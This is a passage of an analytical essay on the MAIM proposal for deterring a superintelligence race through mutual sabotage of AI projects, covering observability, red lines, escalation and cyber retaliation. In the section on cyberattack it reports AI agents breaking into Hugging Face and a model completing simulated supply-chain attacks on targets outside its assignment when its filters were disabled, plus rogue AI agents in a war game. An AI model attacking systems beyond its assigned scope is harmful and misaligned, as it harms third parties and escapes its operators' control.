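*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the most detailed doubts. He wants to prevent superintelligence and thinks MAIM is too weak to do it. Developers who discover interference with a model in training can restore the last good version. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Damaging all of an AI project's hardware would be harder, because it may be of several types, in many places and under different owners.

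Abecassis has also watched tabletop exercises that simulate the race. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted development. He admits the sample is small, and the players could only guess at the effects of attacks that nobody has carried out.

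Delay might be enough for the country that is behind. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in the period up to 2025. If sabotage delayed the United States by six months and China not at all, the lead would disappear, and with it the danger of domination. But mutual sabotage would slow both countries. If each lost a third of its working time, China would need nine months instead of six to reach the United States' current position.

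Hendrycks and Khoja ask for only a few years, during which governments could develop better inspections. But even that could require many attacks, and the victim would learn from each one. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and better-hidden nuclear programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War ten years later. A government that lost a data centre would probably try to put the next one underground or spread the work among many smaller sites.

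### Knowing when to attack

A saboteur first has to know that a dangerous project exists. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains how hard this could be. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which leave little physical evidence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials by releasing R1, a model that cost much less than its American competitors.

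Arnold has three further worries. A breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence agency can report it. The work is spread across many laboratories, so agencies have a lot to watch. Spying can also start a crisis, because a spy who learns how far a rival has progressed may also learn how to copy its work.

The mistakes could be false alarms or missed threats. China might stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or American agencies might miss a new design and do nothing until it was too late.

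Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has started a secret bid this year. Intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 90 per cent of the time and wrongly report a nonexistent one 10 per cent of the time. A reported bid would then have only about a 32 per cent chance of being real, so about two out of three attacks based on such reports would hit a harmless project. A frightened government might still attack. If it would lose 500 units from a real bid, waiting after a report has an expected loss of about 160. If an attack would reliably stop the bid but carry a 10 per cent risk of a general war with a loss of 1,000, attacking has an expected loss of 100. Attacking would therefore be rational, even though the report was probably false and the attack could start a nuclear crisis.

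Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information is dangerous, but they say it would be just as dangerous without MAIM. They propose inspections, and they think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular. A government needs inspections to know whether to carry out its threat, but it gets the inspections only if the threat already works. It could avoid this problem by threatening something easier to find, such as a power station, but that would be ordinary blackmail.

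Inspections would also expose many secrets. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe trace this old arms control problem to the fact that military and civilian AI are often identical.

Even a government with perfect information would have to decide how much AI progress is too much. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the intelligence recursion. Wildeford and Delaney expect *salami slicing*, in which a country reaches that line through many small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that a model that is better at programming is also better at AI research, whatever its developers intended, and that developers often can't predict a model's abilities. He thinks it could be too late to respond once thousands of AI systems are doing the research. Hendrycks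 and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence.

They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly how much damage would lead it to retaliate. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has specified what a pilot would have to do to be shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that NATO would never fire.

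These examples support MAIM less than they seem to. When a country has a nationwide blackout or a foreign jet crosses its border, both governments know that it has happened and are unsure only about the response. With AI research, neither may know that anything has happened. The Americans could cross a Chinese red line by accident, or the Chinese could attack because they mistakenly believed the Americans had crossed one.

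Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, both of which are easier to detect than a recursion. But a line there would forbid a lot of useful and profitable AI, so governments would agree to it only if they were much more frightened than they are now.

### Escalation

An attack on an American data centre would be an attack on the United States. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. In that case, the United States could deter China from sabotage, and China's threat of sabotage would not deter the United States.

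Rehman and colleagues doubt that either country could carry out the threat in full. In Mazarr's summary of their argument, each country contains hundreds of AI-related targets, and neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. They also expect each government to study the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

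Hendrycks and Khoja think such critics are really objecting to the race to superintelligence, since a frightened government might attack even if no one had written about MAIM. Russia, whose own AI industry is weak, might even prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. A known ladder of smaller steps would give every government other options to try before open war.

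This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would make the race safe. But adopting MAIM would also change what armed forces do in peacetime. A Chinese cyber unit ordered to be ready to disable American data centres at short notice would have to break into them well in advance. If American engineers found the intruders, they could not easily tell whether China was preparing for an emergency or starting an attack.

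The two parts of the reply are also hard to combine. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage works whether or not the victim knows who did it, and they also want early sabotage to show the rival that it has crossed a line. An unexplained fire at a data centre can slow a project, but the owners can't learn from it whose line they have crossed or what they should do to avoid another.

Their Iranian example is discouraging too. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, yet holding its programme back still took years of sabotage, killings of scientists and, in June 2025, American bombing. By the spring of 2026 the United States and Iran were at war. The war had other causes as well, but the case is a poor example of controlled escalation. No country has tried a similar campaign against a rival with hundreds of nuclear warheads.

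Mazarr would rather remove the temptation to attack. He wants the United States and China to promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. The United States would also watch foreign AI programmes closely and keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind. His plan centres on making American society more resilient to AI threats, through much stronger cybersecurity, better protection for critical infrastructure, public training and preparations for disaster recovery. This would include hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain much by attacking it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. These proposals are much closer to the nuclear idea of a secure second strike than MAIM is.

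Protecting data centres would contradict MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay vulnerable. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest. If he is right, protecting data centres removes a cause of war with little drawback. But if recursive self-improvement could produce a decisive lead within a year, the same protection would let a country finish a system that nobody else could stop. Mazarr accepts that governments might act dangerously if they merely believed a sudden leap was coming.

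### What China would have to believe

Delaney breaks MAIM into three premises, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives each a rough probability:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China attacks effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If both of those hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

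Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM describes what will happen. These probabilities are one researcher's guesses, and the result would be 51 per cent if each were 80 per cent, or under 13 per cent if each were 50 per cent. The second premise is also a strange test of deterrence because it requires China to attack. If the threat alone kept the United States from racing, MAIM would have worked, but the premise would be false.

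China's leaders may not accept the first premise. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Even if it does, China might keep enough nuclear weapons to protect itself. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also doubts that AGI would make a disarming strike reliable. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, warns that leaders will act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true.

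Chinese leaders who accepted the first premise could still decide against an attack. They might expect to copy or steal American models quickly enough to keep up. They might also think that bombing data centres is something countries don't do, although Delaney suggests that this inhibition would weaken if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

Most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and a president could present a slowdown as a response to his own safety concerns. China could make this easier by slowing down too. But the US government might not believe China's threat until it was too late, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

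Nuclear weapons affect the first two premises in opposite directions. If China is confident that its missiles would survive, it can sabotage an American project with less fear of devastating retaliation, but it also has less reason to, because the missiles would protect it from the worst that a superintelligent America could do. If China fears losing its missiles, it has a strong motive to attack but much less protection from the consequences. MAIM works best if China feels safe enough to attack now but expects not to be safe later. A government in that position is dangerous because it has a reason to attack while it still can, so it would be risky to make peace depend on China being in that position.

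In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) treats MAIM as an example of AI hype. That seems too dismissive, because governments that routinely spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks will surely consider sabotaging a project that frightens them. It is much less certain that the prospect of sabotage would deter anyone.

### Cyberattack as retaliation

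AI could also support a threat much closer to nuclear retaliation. Suppose that the United States and China could each use AI to shut down the other's electricity, banks and water, and that neither could protect itself. Each government could then wait until its rival did something intolerable and respond by wrecking the rival's economy, instead of having to guess when the rival's research had become dangerous.

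AI systems became much better at hacking in 2026. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company. On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, according to its *Path to Astra*. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, it completed a simulated supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they trust) on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

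Breaking into a company, or a simulation of one, is much easier than keeping a country's power off for a month. The same skills help defenders find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Nobody knows yet whether attackers or defenders will gain more, and the answer could change with each new model.

It would be hard to make cyber retaliation as certain as nuclear retaliation. A missile in a submarine still works after the enemy learns it exists, but a way into a computer network may stop working as soon as the network's owner learns of it. A government therefore can't prove it has such access without risking losing it. Some intrusions do last, however. American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, which China denied. AI might also find new ways in as fast as defenders closed the old ones, so a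 country could be confident in its ability to retaliate without relying on any particular route.

Nuclear retaliation needs only a few surviving weapons, whereas a national shutdown needs many attacks to succeed at once. Suppose a country has prepared attacks on 20 regional power networks, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of working after the enemy has gone on alert. At least one will almost certainly work, which would be enough to deter if each attack were a warhead aimed at a city. But the chance that 15 or more will work is about 1 in 23,000. The odds would be far better if all 20 networks shared the same flaw, but a single repair could then protect all of them.

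The victim of an AI-enabled cyberattack quite likely would not know who launched it, a possibility Brodie thought preposterous for an atomic attack. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's code and habits. An AI system could also attack without any government's order. *Infinite Potential* reports that attribution emerged as a key need when RAND had participants play American national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

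The Hugging Face attack shows how confusing it could be to work out who was responsible. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would have had a week to decide whether the United States had attacked it, and American officials could have sincerely issued a false denial.

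Investigators often identify the attacker eventually. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military eight months later. A threat to retaliate after eight months could still deter, but only if the victim's government was sure of its evidence and still wanted revenge.

Cyberattacks have so far done tiny damage by nuclear standards. The White House estimated NotPetya's cost at about $10 billion. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by working the switches by hand. McNamara's standard for deterring the Soviet Union was the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of its population. A months-long blackout across a whole country could kill a great many people as hospitals, water pumps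 and food deliveries failed. But no cyberattack has caused one, and the victim would be repairing the damage throughout.

Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the American power grid is weak evidence for a cyber deterrent. They note that American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, so the threat of nuclear retaliation may be why nobody has attacked the grid.

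The threat of cyber retaliation could still deter acts that bring a smaller gain. If retaliation would do 50 units of harm to a country, even the certainty of it would not deter an act that gains the country 100. But a one-in-two chance of retaliation would deter an act that gains it 20, because the expected harm is 25. Sabotaging one of a rival's data centres might well bring a gain of about 20, so if both countries are vulnerable to cyberattack, the threats behind MAIM could be harder to carry out.
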